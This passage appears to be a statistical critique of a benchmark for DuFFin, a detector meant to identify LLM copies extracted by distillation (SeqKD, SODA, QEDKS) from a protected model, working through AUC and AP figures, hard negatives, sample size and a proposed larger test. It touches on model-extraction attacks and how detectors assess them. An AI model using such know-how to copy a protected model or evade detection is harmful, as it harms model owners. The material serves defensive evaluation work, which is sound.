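Three extracted models and four controls form twelve pairs. The QEDKS copy outranks two controls and the other copies outrank none, so the AUC is 2/12, or 0.167. The extracted models stand at ranks 3, 6 and 7, which gives

AP = (1/3 + 2/6 + 3/7) / 3 = 0.37

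Random scores would average 0.58 with this mix of models, and the worst possible ranking would still get 0.32.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top scorer, comes from the same developer as the protected model. In one respect this makes it an excellent hard negative, because it has its own weights and a useful detector must be able to tell a model with similar training from a copy. But developers often train their smaller models on the answers of larger ones, and the benchmark contains no evidence on whether that happened here. If it did, DuFFin was right to rank this model first, and its label as a negative is wrong.

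DuFFin's AUC is below chance whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is left out (2/9, or 0.22) or counted as a copy (5/12, or 0.42). Either way, DuFFin ranks the SeqKD and SODA copies at the bottom.

Qwen2.5-7B is the more informative comparison, since all three copies started from it. SeqKD and SODA lowered its score by 13 and 12 questions out of 508, while QEDKS raised it by 96. That increase may come from copying or from getting better at exams. DuFFin counts every shared answer, including the correct ones, and the QEDKS copy was the most accurate of the three. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 217 questions. Scoring only the questions that the protected model gets wrong, as Stemma and the AKH baseline do, would help separate the two explanations.

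Seven models are too few to support firm conclusions. There are 35 ways to distribute three extracted models over seven ranks, so random scores would produce a perfect ranking about once in 35 tries. Four of the 35 give an AUC of 0.167 or lower, so random scores would do this badly about 11% of the time. With four controls, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of 53%.

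The three extracted models are not fully separate cases either, because SODA continues training from the SeqKD copy, and the scores of those two models differ by a single question. Each method was used to make only one copy, with no repeated seeds, so it is unknown how much a second QEDKS copy would differ from the first. Liu and colleagues conclude that DuFFin does not reliably identify extracted models. Their result gives no reason to trust DuFFin, but the test is too small to show that it performs worse than chance.

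A larger test of this kind is practical because these copies needed only brief fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 copies. An experimenter could make ten QEDKS copies with different seeds, and ten negatives by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B in the same way on answers written by people or by an unrelated model. If Qwen2.5-7B had already learned something from the protected model's relatives, this would affect both groups equally. Random scores would rank all ten copies above all ten negatives once in 184,756 tries on average.

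Such negatives would still all start from the same model. To test the detector on a competitor with its own pretrained model, the experimenter would have to rebuild both groups from Llama, Mistral and other starting models.
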